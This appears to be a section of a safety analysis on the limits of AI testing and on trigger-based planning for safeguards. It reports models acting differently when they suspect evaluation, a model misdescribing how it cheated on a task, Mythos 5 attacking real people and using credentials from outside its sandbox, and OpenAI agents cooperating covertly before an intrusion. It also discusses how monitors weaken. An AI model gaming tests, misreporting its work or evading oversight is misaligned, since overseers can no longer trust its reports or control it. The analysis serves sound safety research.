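The capabilities of current systems are also hard to measure. A test stops being informative once models pass nearly all of it, as happened with METR's time-horizon tasks in early 2026. Testers can also underestimate a model because they gave it poor instructions or too little computing power, or because the model hid what it could do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, but lists that possibility among the limitations of its assessment. Axios'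 *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that testers are struggling with the pace of development and the cost of computing just as models become harder to measure.

Measuring a model's propensity to resist human control is harder still. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for doing so. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training made a model better behaved or only better at the benchmarks.

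### What a clean record can prove

A tester might set the threshold aside and simply count how often a model does something disastrous. If the chance of failure is *p* in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is

$$(1-p)^n$$

After a clean run, statisticians ask how large *p* could be before such a run became surprising. By convention, they set the limit where a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

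$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the "rule of three", if a system has not failed in n trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure, the bound is about 1%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, and a single failure among them would raise the bound to about 1.6 in a million.

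A one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe per task may still be too high. For the total chance over a billion tasks to stay below 1%, the chance per task has to be below one in 100 billion. Showing that by testing takes about 300 billion trials without a catastrophe.

Software is easy to run repeatedly, so three million trials are feasible. It is harder to meet the formula's conditions, which are that the trials are independent and resemble real use, and that testers notice every failure.

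Running 300 scenarios 10,000 times each gives three million trials. But if the model's behaviour depends almost entirely on the scenario, these provide little more evidence than 300 trials would. Even if none of them fail, as many as one scenario in a hundred could still lead to failure.

It is worse if the tests don't resemble real use, because no number of trials can make up for that. Suppose one real task in 10,000 gives a model a genuine chance to escape oversight, and the model takes it half the time, so that it fails on one real task in 20,000. If the test set contains no such chance, the model could pass all three million trials, and the formula would give a bound 50 times lower than the true failure rate. With thirty million such trials, the bound would be 500 times too low.

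Tests for loss of control leave out the cases that matter most, because no safe test can give a model real power over people who could not take that power back.

### Models that suspect a test

When a model recognises or suspects that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, the test can differ from real use even if the tasks look the same. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than the company's other recent models. Anthropic says this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger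 bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026).

In the worst case, a model would behave perfectly whenever it suspected a test. If it suspected one in 96% of trials, only the other 4% would show how it behaves when it doesn't. Three million clean trials would then count as only 120,000, and the upper bound would rise from one in a million to one in 40,000. Even that assumes that the unsuspicious 4% are typical. A model is probably least suspicious when a scenario looks ordinary, so the trials with the most tempting opportunities to misbehave may be the least informative.

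The 96% figure does not show that suspicion changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, because a model can suspect a test and still act as it otherwise would. Even if suspicion does change behaviour, it distorts the results only if it is more common in tests than in real use. If the model suspected a test equally often in its ordinary work, its behaviour would change there too.

Researchers have some evidence that a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the system card for Mythos 5.2, in which Anthropic describes its tests of the model. For each transcript of an automated audit, an investigator used tools that read the model's internal states, and a judge scored the findings. In 43% of transcripts, the judge concluded that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped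 a real choice. For three earlier models, the figures were between 32% and 36%. But cheema found little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or whether it changed for better or worse.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that estimates how much a model's behavior changes when it is told it is being tested. Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, was given a task with a tempting way to cheat. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in 7% when the instructions began with a sentence explaining that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. The same sentence made little difference to the previous model, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it.

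The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. They concern one task, chosen because it had been the most revealing in earlier work. A plain statement about testing is also a stronger cue than a vague suspicion. Still, someone who measured only the 7% rate would have underestimated the other rate by a factor of five.

The same experiments show why testers can't assume that they notice every failure. Fable 5.2 hardly cheated in most of peralice's other test environments. When the automatic grader did flag cheating, peralice at first thought the grader was faulty, because the model's explanations sounded innocent. peralice then looked more closely and found that the model had misdescribed its solutions. If reviewers catch only a third of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate that they calculate from a clean record is three times too low.

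A model can also behave worse when it suspects it is being tested. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations for UK AISI. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it acknowledged that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, and they advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seemed to think that nothing was real.

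A model that suspects it is being tested might behave better or worse than one that doesn't, so testers cannot correct their results by a standard amount. They also can't be sure what caused an improvement. Help Net Security reports tests in which Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it) in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 in only 3.1%. Either better training or a better ability to recognise tests would produce a fall like that. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagreed about which of these explained why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5.

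A clean result is therefore much weaker evidence than a bad one. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and a test catches 90% of dangerous models that don't recognise it. If dangerous models never recognise the test, passing it lowers the chance of danger to about 1%. If they recognise it 96% of the time and then behave well, the test catches only 3.6% of them, and passing lowers the chance only to 9.7%. Failing would still be strong evidence of danger, as long as safe models rarely fail.

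### Safety that depends on limited ability

Anthropic weighed evidence of this kind in its August risk report and rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as low. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that this was up from very low in February.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that part of the report for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk as of July was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld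 from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's review was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could judge whether the evidence supported the conclusion, but they did not look for misalignment in the models themselves. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication, although it made no redactions.

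The reviewers' doubts about Anthropic's methods weaken its "low" risk rating, even though they agreed with it. If Anthropic would have arrived at "low" whether the risk was low or moderate, the rating cannot help anyone tell the two apart. The reviewers based their own best guess mostly on what the models could not yet do.

If a model is safe because it lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe, a more capable successor may not be, and successors arrive quickly. The October review covered the situation in July. At the doubling time of 3.6 months that METR reported in November, the length of task that AI can complete grows by a factor of about 1.8 in three months. The review was therefore already becoming outdated when METR published it, although task length is only a rough guide to the abilities that matter for loss of control.

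While AI models are too limited to cause a catastrophe, those limits keep people safe. Before that changes, developers need another safeguard, such as containment that works against a capable model or good evidence about what the model will try to do. If the safeguard takes a year to build and abilities double every 3.6 months, the models' abilities will grow about tenfold during the work. Developers therefore have to start by the time their models reach about a tenth of the dangerous level. Tests at that stage would correctly show that the models could not cause a catastrophe, so a company that waited for a worrying result would start too late.

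Monitoring is one possible replacement. Developers commonly use a second AI system to review an agent's actions and written reasoning, and to stop the agent before it does harm. But monitoring may become harder too. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) used UK AISI's tests of new models to track the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour. Many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. A monitor that works on this year's models may need replacing by the time developers depend on it.

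### What incidents add

Real incidents avoid some of the weaknesses of tests, because nobody designed them and the damage is real. Axios reported that in July 2026, during safety testing, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without human direction. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how the company's agents had been communicating and collaborating beforehand.

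After such an incident, nobody can reasonably argue that AI systems never do this sort of thing. The incident gives much less information about when similar behaviour could become catastrophic. In an industry with long experience, engineers can turn near misses into a risk estimate by multiplying two numbers:

rate of catastrophe = rate of near misses × chance that a near miss becomes a catastrophe

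If a kind of pump failure happens ten times a year across all nuclear power plants, and one in 10,000 of those failures would cause a meltdown, the risk is one meltdown per 1,000 years on average. Engineers can work out the one in 10,000 because they know what other equipment would also have to fail. Nobody knows what fraction of AI incidents would lead to catastrophe. That fraction also changes as models improve, because an intrusion that a company can contain this year might be impossible to contain if a more capable system attempted it.

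Even the rate of near misses is hard to estimate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

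Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet during such tests, and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. After discovering the fourth, it searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other incident as severe. That is four in 481 million, or one in 120 million. The two rates differ by a factor of about 2,500, although they are based on nearly the same incidents. Most of the 481 million transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to attack anyone, so they are weak evidence of what it does when it has one.

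The fourth incident also shows how long a failure can go unnoticed. It happened in a January 2026 test of an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's first search missed it, and the company found it only in August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR. In March, METR (2026) had judged the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6's misaligned actions to be very low but not negligible. METR said it would have been less confident if the model had not been in public use for weeks without major incidents. The January incident came before that public use, so it does not show that METR was wrong. But how reassuring a lack of known incidents should be depends on how thoroughly people looked for them.

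Counts of incidents also rise when companies use more AI, give it more access or look harder for problems. Reported incidents might therefore double in a year without the danger increasing. They might also fall while the danger grows, if models become better at avoiding notice.

### The case for testing anyway

Tests are still useful for detecting a danger that has arrived, even though they can't show that one is far away. Developers can fix a problem only after someone finds it. The investigation of Mythos 5 gave Anthropic and other developers specific behaviour to train against, whatever caused later models to improve.

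Early models also provide evidence about later ones, because developers usually build new models with similar methods. A flaw in one model is therefore a reason to look for it in the next. In its risk report, Anthropic relies partly on experience with its earlier models to argue that severe, unknown misalignment is unlikely in its current ones. If AI systems become dangerous gradually, clumsy, unsuccessful attempts to evade control should come before competent ones, giving people some warning and perhaps several chances to respond.

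Researchers can also test their audits by deliberately training a model to have a hidden flaw, then asking a team that doesn't know about the flaw to audit the model. This measures the detection rate, but the rule of three applies here too. If a team finds all of 20 planted flaws, we can be 95% confident only that it would miss less than about 14% of flaws of that kind. Flaws that arise by accident in training may be harder to find.

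The main objection is that the most dangerous systems may differ from earlier ones in the ways that matter. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, made this argument in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022), well before models routinely detected signs that they were being tested. He gave four reasons, each with a nickname.

Training that punishes bad behaviour may produce a model that behaves well or one that is good at not getting caught, and the test results can look the same. This is called the "Lance Armstrong problem", after the cyclist who passed drug tests for years while doping. It was once a thought experiment, but researchers now try to measure it because models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness.

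An AI system might sincerely behave well while people can correct it and behave differently when they no longer can. Karnofsky calls this the "King Lear problem," after the Shakespeare play in which Lear gives his kingdom to the daughters who flatter him, and they turn on him once he can't take it back. Keeping an AI from knowing it is being tested would not solve this problem, because the situation in which people can no longer correct the system does not exist yet.

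He compares today's AI to "lab mice", since researchers have to study human-like dangers in systems that lack some of the relevant human abilities. A system that can't form a long-term plan to deceive people will pass every test for such plans. AI has gained many abilities since 2022, which weakens this objection, but it still applies to whatever current models can't do. The last of the four, the "first contact problem", is that AI far more capable than people might act in ways nobody has thought to test for, much as a society can't prepare for visitors it knows nothing about.

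Karnofsky's reasons show that good behaviour in weaker, supervised systems is limited evidence about stronger, unsupervised ones, not that advanced AI will be dangerous. The strength of that evidence depends largely on how gradually capability and supervision change. If each model is only slightly more capable and less supervised than the last, testers can compare their predictions with what happens and correct their methods as they go, which a large jump would prevent.

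Anthropic's risk report acknowledges that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale, which would weaken its argument based on experience with earlier models. Cotra thinks it is hard to say confidently how high the risk could be, even over the next few months, because nobody knows whether AI systems that improve AI will suddenly produce one that could overpower governments. She wants companies and outside investigators to publish far more of their raw evidence so that other scientists can check the conclusions. That would make faulty tests easier to find, but the evidence would still come from models that already exist.

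## How can one plan by rates of change when the date is unknown?

Nobody can test how close an AI model is to causing a catastrophe, but developers can often measure how fast a relevant ability is growing and estimate how long a safeguard will take to build. If they also guess what level of ability would be dangerous, they can work out the lower level at which they have to start building. They can then plan to start when models reach that level instead of in a fixed year such as 2028. The agency that manages London's flood defences has planned in a similar way since 2012, and cryptographers have a related rule for deciding when to replace old codes.

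### From the threshold to the trigger

The calculation needs five inputs:

- *x*, the current level of a measured quantity, such as the length of task that AI can complete
- *d*, the quantity's doubling time
- *X*, the threshold at which the hazard becomes possible, which for AI is a guess
- *L*, the lead time of the protection
- *M*, a margin for late measurement, because some time passes before anyone notices that the quantity has reached a given level

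The time left before the quantity reaches the threshold is its doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings still to come:

$$\text{time left} = d\,\log_2\left(\frac{X}{x}\right)$$

Work on the protection has to start while the time left is at least *L* + *M*. The trigger is the level at which the two are equal:

$$x_{\text{trigger}} = X \cdot 2^{-(L+M)/d}$$

In other words, we count how many doublings fit into the lead time plus the margin, and halve the threshold once for each.

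Suppose a safeguard takes 18 months to build and the margin is three months, so *L* + *M* is 21 months. If the doubling time is seven months, the quantity doubles three times in that period, and the trigger is 1/8 of the threshold. If the doubling time is four months, the quantity doubles 5.25 times, and the trigger is about 1/38 of the threshold. So when AI improves faster, work has to start while the models look less dangerous.

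If the hazard becomes possible at a time horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, the trigger is 250 hours at the slower pace and 53 hours at the faster one. Models starting at a horizon of 40 hours would reach the first trigger in about 18 months and the second in less than two months. At the 3.6-month doubling time that METR reported in November 2026, the trigger would be 35 hours, and the models would already have passed it.

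### What a trigger corrects

The formula for the time left is the same one forecasters use to date the Automated Coder, but a trigger differs from a date when growth doesn't follow the forecast.

Suppose the threshold is 64 times the current level, which is six doublings away, and planners expect a doubling every seven months. They expect the hazard in month 42, so with *L* + *M* at 21 months they should start in month 21, when they expect the quantity to be at 1/8 of the threshold. Some planners commit to the month and others commit to the level. If neither group revises its plan, the results are as follows:

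| Actual doubling time | Hazard becomes possible | Protection if work starts in month 21 | Protection if work starts at 1/8 of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | month 24 | 18 months late | 9 months late |
| 7 months | month 42 | on time | on time |
| 14 months | month 84 | 42 months early | 21 months early |

The trigger halves the error because planners who use it observe the first three doublings and rely on the forecast only for the last three. They can reduce the error further by re-estimating the doubling time as they go. At the four-month pace, work should have started in month 3, so planners who notice the faster pace in month 6 and start at once will be only three months late.

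Nobody can correct the threshold this way, because nobody observes it in advance. A tenfold error in *X* is 3.3 doublings, or 13 months at a four-month doubling time and 23 months at a seven-month one. If the true threshold is a tenth of the guess, the protection will be late by that much. At the seven-month pace, the planners' trigger (1/8 of their guess) would be above the true threshold, so they would start work after the hazard became possible. They can guard against this by dividing the trigger by ten. If their first guess was right, they will have started 13 to 23 months earlier than necessary.

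Estimates of *X* and *d* do change this much. When AI Futures Project updated its forecasts in April 2026, Kokotajlo adopted a shorter doubling time and a lower target horizon for the Automated Coder. For someone who needed 21 months to prepare for that milestone, the trigger would have fallen eightfold in a few months, from about 425 hours to 53. The latest time to start preparing would have moved from almost four years away to less than two.

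However, the longest horizon at 80% success, the measure Kokotajlo was using, was about an hour and a half that April, far below both triggers. Someone using the simple formula would have planned to keep measuring both before and after the revision. A large disagreement about dates matters less when the measured quantity is well below or well above every plausible trigger.

The method makes planners less dependent on forecasting, but they still have to estimate *X* and *d*, and an error in either can cause the protection to arrive too late.

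### How often to test

A trigger is useful only if someone notices when a model reaches it. Between two tests that are τ months apart, the quantity grows by a factor of 2^(τ/*d*). To keep that growth below a chosen factor *g*, testers need

$$\tau \le d\,\log_2 g$$

Evaluators have to test at least once per doubling time to catch each doubling. To keep growth between tests below 50%, they have to test every 4.1 months if the doubling time is seven months, and every 2.3 months if it is four.

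The testing interval also determines much of the margin. In the worst case, the quantity reaches the trigger just after one test, and nobody finds out until after the next one. The margin therefore has to cover a full interval plus the time to analyse the results. Testing every two months, with a month for analysis, requires the three-month margin used above. With yearly tests the margin would be 13 months. At a four-month doubling time, the trigger would then fall from 1/38 of the threshold to 1/215, so a developer that tests rarely has to start building its safeguards much earlier.

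A company needs to test each new AI model before giving it wide access, as well as testing on a fixed schedule, because ability rises in steps as new models arrive. If it only tests every two months, it can give a new model wide access the day after a test and leave it untested for almost two months.

Measurement error can matter as much as timing. METR's central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, well below a trigger of 53 hours, but the upper end of its confidence interval was 66 hours, above the trigger. If acting late is much worse than acting early, planners should compare the upper end with the trigger. More precise tests then let them wait longer without taking more risk.

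### Lead times from seconds to years

Some protections work almost at once. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system that tracks the models running on the company's research infrastructure and can stop them, halting a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the other safeguards around this system, including closed environments for models in research, and alignment tests and close monitoring for models that staff use.

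A law is at the other extreme. Legislators have to draft and pass it, and its main duties may start more than a year after that. Because lead times differ so much, each protection needs its own trigger:

| Lead time plus margin | Trigger at a 7-month doubling time | Trigger at a 4-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds | almost the threshold itself | almost the threshold itself |
| 3 months | 3/4 of the threshold | 3/5 |
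| 12 months | 3/10 | 1/8 |
| 21 months | 1/8 | 1/38 |
| 3 years | 1/35 | 1/512 |

The 35 seconds start when someone decides to stop the model, which may be long after it first does something wrong. Anthropic took until August 2026 to find an intrusion that one of its models had committed in January. A fast halt makes almost no difference in a case like that, because nearly all of the delay comes before the decision. For anyone who doesn't have a system like OpenAI's yet, the lead time that matters is the time it takes to build one. The system also works only on OpenAI's own infrastructure, so it would not help against a copy running somewhere else.

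### When the trigger has already passed

Planners may find that the quantity is already above the trigger. Suppose AI's time horizon is 40 hours and doubles every four months, and planners fear the threshold could be as low as 200 hours. The time horizon would reach 200 hours after 2.3 doublings, or about nine months, but the safeguard and its margin require 21 months.

One remedy is to build the safeguard faster. The planners could have it ready within nine months by spending more money, accepting a cruder version or skipping approval steps.

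Another is pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities. Rearranging the formula for the time left gives the shortest doubling time at which the protection will still be ready:

$$d_{\min} = \frac{L+M}{\log_2(X/x)}$$

In this example, AI developers would have to slow down by more than half, from a doubling every four months to one about every nine months.

The planners can also try to raise the threshold by getting companies to withhold permissions from their models and getting defenders to repair weak software. To gain the full 21 months this way, they would have to raise it from 200 hours to about 1,500. In practice they would probably combine all three. If none of these works, they will at least know from the method that they will be about a year late.

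### Mosca's inequality

Cryptographers have had to plan for a hazard of this kind since they learned that a large quantum computer could break the codes that protect most internet traffic. A quantum computer uses quantum physics to solve certain problems far faster than ordinary machines. Nobody knows when someone will build one large enough. Mosca (2015) argued in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers* that organisations have to switch to new codes before then, and even earlier if their data must stay secret for a long time.

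The rule named after him compares three lengths of time. Let *s* be the number of years that data must stay secret, *m* the years needed to migrate to a new code, and *z* the years until someone can break the old one. An organisation should worry if

$$s + m > z$$

The organisation keeps using the old code until it finishes migrating, *m* years from now. Data it encrypts on the last day must stay secret for another *s* years. An eavesdropper can record the encrypted data and read it once the code is broken, so the old code must remain unbroken for *s* + *m* years.

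If a hospital's records must stay secret for ten years and migration takes five, the old code has to last 15 years. If the hospital expects the code to last 20, it must start migrating within five years. In the terms of the trigger method, *z* is the time left and *m* is the lead time. The trigger method has no equivalent of *s*, which is needed here because migrating later can't protect data that someone has already copied. Similarly, AI developers can't recall copies of a model's weights after publishing them, so the model has to stay safe for as long as people will use it, including with tools that don't exist yet.

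Mosca's inequality still requires an estimate of *z*, and Mosca gave his own probability of someone breaking RSA-2048, a widely used code, by a particular date. But a rough estimate is often enough. If *s* + *m* is 15 years and experts' estimates of *z* run from 10 to 30 years, the hospital can see that waiting is risky without settling the experts' disagreement.

A surprise can also shorten *z* overnight. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at the two companies had found them separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". According to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026), these findings prompted a warning that the US National Security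 Agency issued that week.

Both companies are moving their own systems to post-quantum codes, which are designed to resist quantum computers. They had planned to finish "several years out", but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public. They withheld their methods, so outsiders can't calculate a new value of *z*.

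Such a discovery matters even if nobody can use it yet. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an organisation needs its data to stay secret for three years and needs six years to migrate. If the code will last 12 years, the organisation has three years to spare. If a discovery cuts the code's life to six years, the organisation is three years short and has to halve its migration time to catch up. If the code will last only two years, even an instant migration comes too late for some of the data already sent.

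Anthropic and OpenAI could speed up their migration only because cryptographers had already done most of the work. They had spent years developing replacement codes to deal with quantum computers, and these codes rest on different mathematics that doesn't share the newly found weaknesses. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who wrote in July that there could not be a better time for AI to get good at breaking codes, because the switch to new ones was already under way, except if AI undermines *all* the hard problems that codes rely on.

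### Thames Estuary 2100

London's flood planners face a hazard that grows far more slowly than AI, but their protections also take far longer to build. The Thames Barrier, a line of movable gates across the river in east London, closes to keep out storm tides. Engineers designed it in the 1970s to last 60 years. *Climate change adaptation and risk management case studies* (2024), from Germany's development agency, GIZ, puts the lead time for a major change to the defences at 20 to 30 years. If the planners waited until the barrier was visibly too low, London could be exposed for decades.

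They also did not know how fast the sea would rise. A defence built for the worst case might waste billions of pounds, while one built for the average case might be too low. Canada in Changing Climate's *Managing uncertainty in the appraisal of adaptation options for addressing sea-level rise* explains that the planners used adaptation pathways because of this uncertainty and the high cost of irreversible decisions.

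A pathway is a sequence of actions, with points at which planners decide whether to continue or switch to another sequence. All the pathways for the Thames begin the same way (London Climate Change Partnership, 2021). While the sea is close to its present level, the authorities maintain and improve the existing defences, which makes sense however fast the sea rises. Later they raise the defences, and eventually they choose between pathways that differ in what happens to the barrier.

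Measurements determine when the decisions are due. *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future*, a paper about the plan, illustrates this trigger method with a graph. A curve of recorded values, such as sea level, rises towards a horizontal line that marks the threshold. The decision date precedes the crossing by the time needed for planning and construction.

One of the thresholds concerns the defences downstream of the barrier. According to London Climate Change Partnership's *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021), it is reached when the water level with a 0.1% chance of occurring in any year at Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, exceeds 5.24 metres above the standard zero for British maps.

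Sea level rises by roughly so many millimetres a year and doesn't double, so the trigger is a fixed distance below the threshold instead of a fraction of it. With a rise of *r* a year, it is

$$x_{\text{trigger}} = X - r\,(L+M)$$

If the extreme level rises by 3.6 millimetres a year and raising the defences takes 15 years, the trigger is 54 millimetres below the threshold, at about 5.19 metres. That is only 1% below the threshold, whereas an AI safeguard that takes 21 months to put in place may need a trigger 97% below its threshold.

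England's Environment Agency, which leads the plan, keeps the required heights fixed and changes the dates. The agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* sets a deadline of 2040 for choosing what to do about the barrier and 2070 for having the chosen option working. The seven options include upgrading the existing barrier and building a new one further downstream. Until it chooses, the agency wants to secure the right to use land for every option, because otherwise someone might build on a site it later needs. Holding land it may never use costs something, but lets the agency delay the choice until it knows more about the sea.

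The first full review of the Thames Estuary 2100 plan changed two of its deadlines for different reasons. Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* records that the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the barrier moved from 2065 to 2050. IET's *Funding gap in crucial plan to protect London from flooding* attributes this to improved climate models, which had shown a greater risk from rising seas. The barrier's replacement date was still 2070, but the deadline for choosing an option moved from 2050 to 2040 because the agency had raised its estimate of the lead time to leave enough room for planning and approval. It also raised its estimate of the time needed to plan the downstream upgrades from five years to 10 to 15 years. A longer lead time brings a deadline forward just as a faster hazard does, so planners who watch only the hazard can miss that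 they have underestimated the lead time.

The Environment Agency checks its indicators every five years and updates the whole plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*. At 3.6 millimetres a year, the sea rises less than two centimetres in five years. A quantity that doubles every four months grows about 33,000-fold in the same time, so AI developers can use London's method but would need to check their indicators more often.

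### Where the method fails

Planners may measure the wrong quantity. Anyone who used the size of quantum computers to estimate how long today's codes would last would have missed the weaknesses that AI helped to find in December. Tracking AI's ability to attack codes might have given them some warning. In July, OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Uncovers Cryptographic Vulnerabilities, Raising Security Concerns* (2026) recorded that Claude models had found previously unknown weaknesses in some proposed post-quantum codes and in weakened versions of AES, a standard code. These findings didn't break any system in use, but they showed that this ability was improving.

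London may have a similar problem. *New Thames barrier will have to be built 20 years earlier, media report* (2026), from the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, relays a *Financial Times* story in which unnamed officials said the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060 instead of 2070. They said frequent closures were wearing it out and leaving too little time for repairs. The sourcing is thin, but if the officials are right, the barrier could wear out before the sea becomes too high for it.

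Planners usually watch several quantities and act when any one reaches its trigger. The Environment Agency monitors ten indicators, including the condition of the defences and how often the barrier closes. It aims to keep closures to an average of 50 a year so that it can maintain the gates. For AI, planners could watch how well models find software flaws, how much access companies give them, and how long a task they can complete. But more indicators mean more false alarms. If each of five independent indicators has a 10% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 41%.

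A sudden jump can leave no time between the trigger and the threshold. If the trigger is 1/38 of the threshold, a new model would have to be 38 times as capable as the last one to skip the whole interval. A fourfold jump would still remove eight of the 21 months, because it equals two doublings of four months each. Planners can allow for jumps by dividing the trigger by the largest jump they consider plausible. But if a jump of almost any size is plausible, no trigger is low enough, and the protection has to be ready before anyone sees a warning. The method's usefulness for AI therefore depends on how smoothly dangerous abilities grow, which is disputed.

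The rate may also change after planners set the trigger. Suppose each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. A trigger set for a steady seven-month doubling time then leaves 19 months instead of 21, and one set for a four-month doubling time leaves 17. AI that speeds up AI research could cause this acceleration, which might be strongest close to the threshold. Planners can use the fastest rate they consider plausible and re-estimate it after every test.

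Estimating a changing rate is difficult even with a century of data. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) reports that the sea at Southend rose by an average of 1.4 millimetres a year between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 millimetres a year between 1990 and 2018. The agency's earlier *Thames Estuary 2100* review (2016) found a rise of about 4.5 millimetres a year between 1999 and 2014. At these rates, a rise of ten centimetres would take about 71, 28 or 22 years. Averaging over a long period hides recent acceleration, but over a short period a few unusual years can look like a trend. AI forecasters have the same difficulty with only a few years of data.

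People may recognise a threshold only after a model has passed it. The Thames planners can calculate the water level that would overtop a wall, but AI developers have no equivalent calculation. METR thought that Anthropic's models might already have crossed one of the company's warning thresholds unnoticed. Planners can treat the threshold as a range and calculate the trigger from its low end. They can also agree in advance to count a threshold as crossed when tests can't rule that out. Both rules make a late start less likely, but they also mean starting some work too early. If the range is very wide, its low end will put the trigger below the current level of AI, and the method then amounts to plain caution, which means starting now.

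A good trigger helps only if someone acts on it. London's government accepts its plan and few people doubt the hazard, yet IET reported a funding gap in the £16 billion programme. The Environment Agency also can't raise all the defences itself, because other owners maintain many of those upstream of the barrier. Meeting the deadlines therefore depends on those owners, landowners and councils as well. In AI, too, the people who measure a danger may have no power to order a response.

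It helps to decide in advance who must act and who will pay, and to make the safe action happen by default. OpenAI designed its halting system to stop model output if the system itself goes down, so that models don't keep running unsupervised. Slow protections have the lowest triggers and are harder to automate, because a legislature still has to vote and a company still has to hire people. If the lead time and margin total 21 months and the doubling time is four months, a company would have to start spending when its models had reached less than 3% of the dangerous level, probably before anything had gone wrong and while its competitors were spending nothing.

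## How fast is AI progress now, and is it speeding up?

A trigger set for a seven-month doubling time comes too late if AI is now improving twice as fast. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because the company's researchers were using AI. Better AI may in turn speed up AI research, a loop called recursive self-improvement. Planners need to know whether this loop will strengthen or weaken to judge whether today's rate will still be roughly right next year.

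### METR's measurement at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on eleven weeks of access to the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff interviewed around 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not try the models itself.

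METR's main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks. Anthropic's models' scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to choose which models to include and what to assume about the spread of difficulty among the test tasks. Other choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. The estimate for Anthropic's models alone may be higher because their earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the recent gains, or because they are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

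Unreleased models make a lasting change in the rate of progress look more likely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could show a single jump, at Mythos, with the same rate before and after. The newer internal models don't fit that pattern, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. However, Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a period before late 2025, which makes the later rise look steeper.

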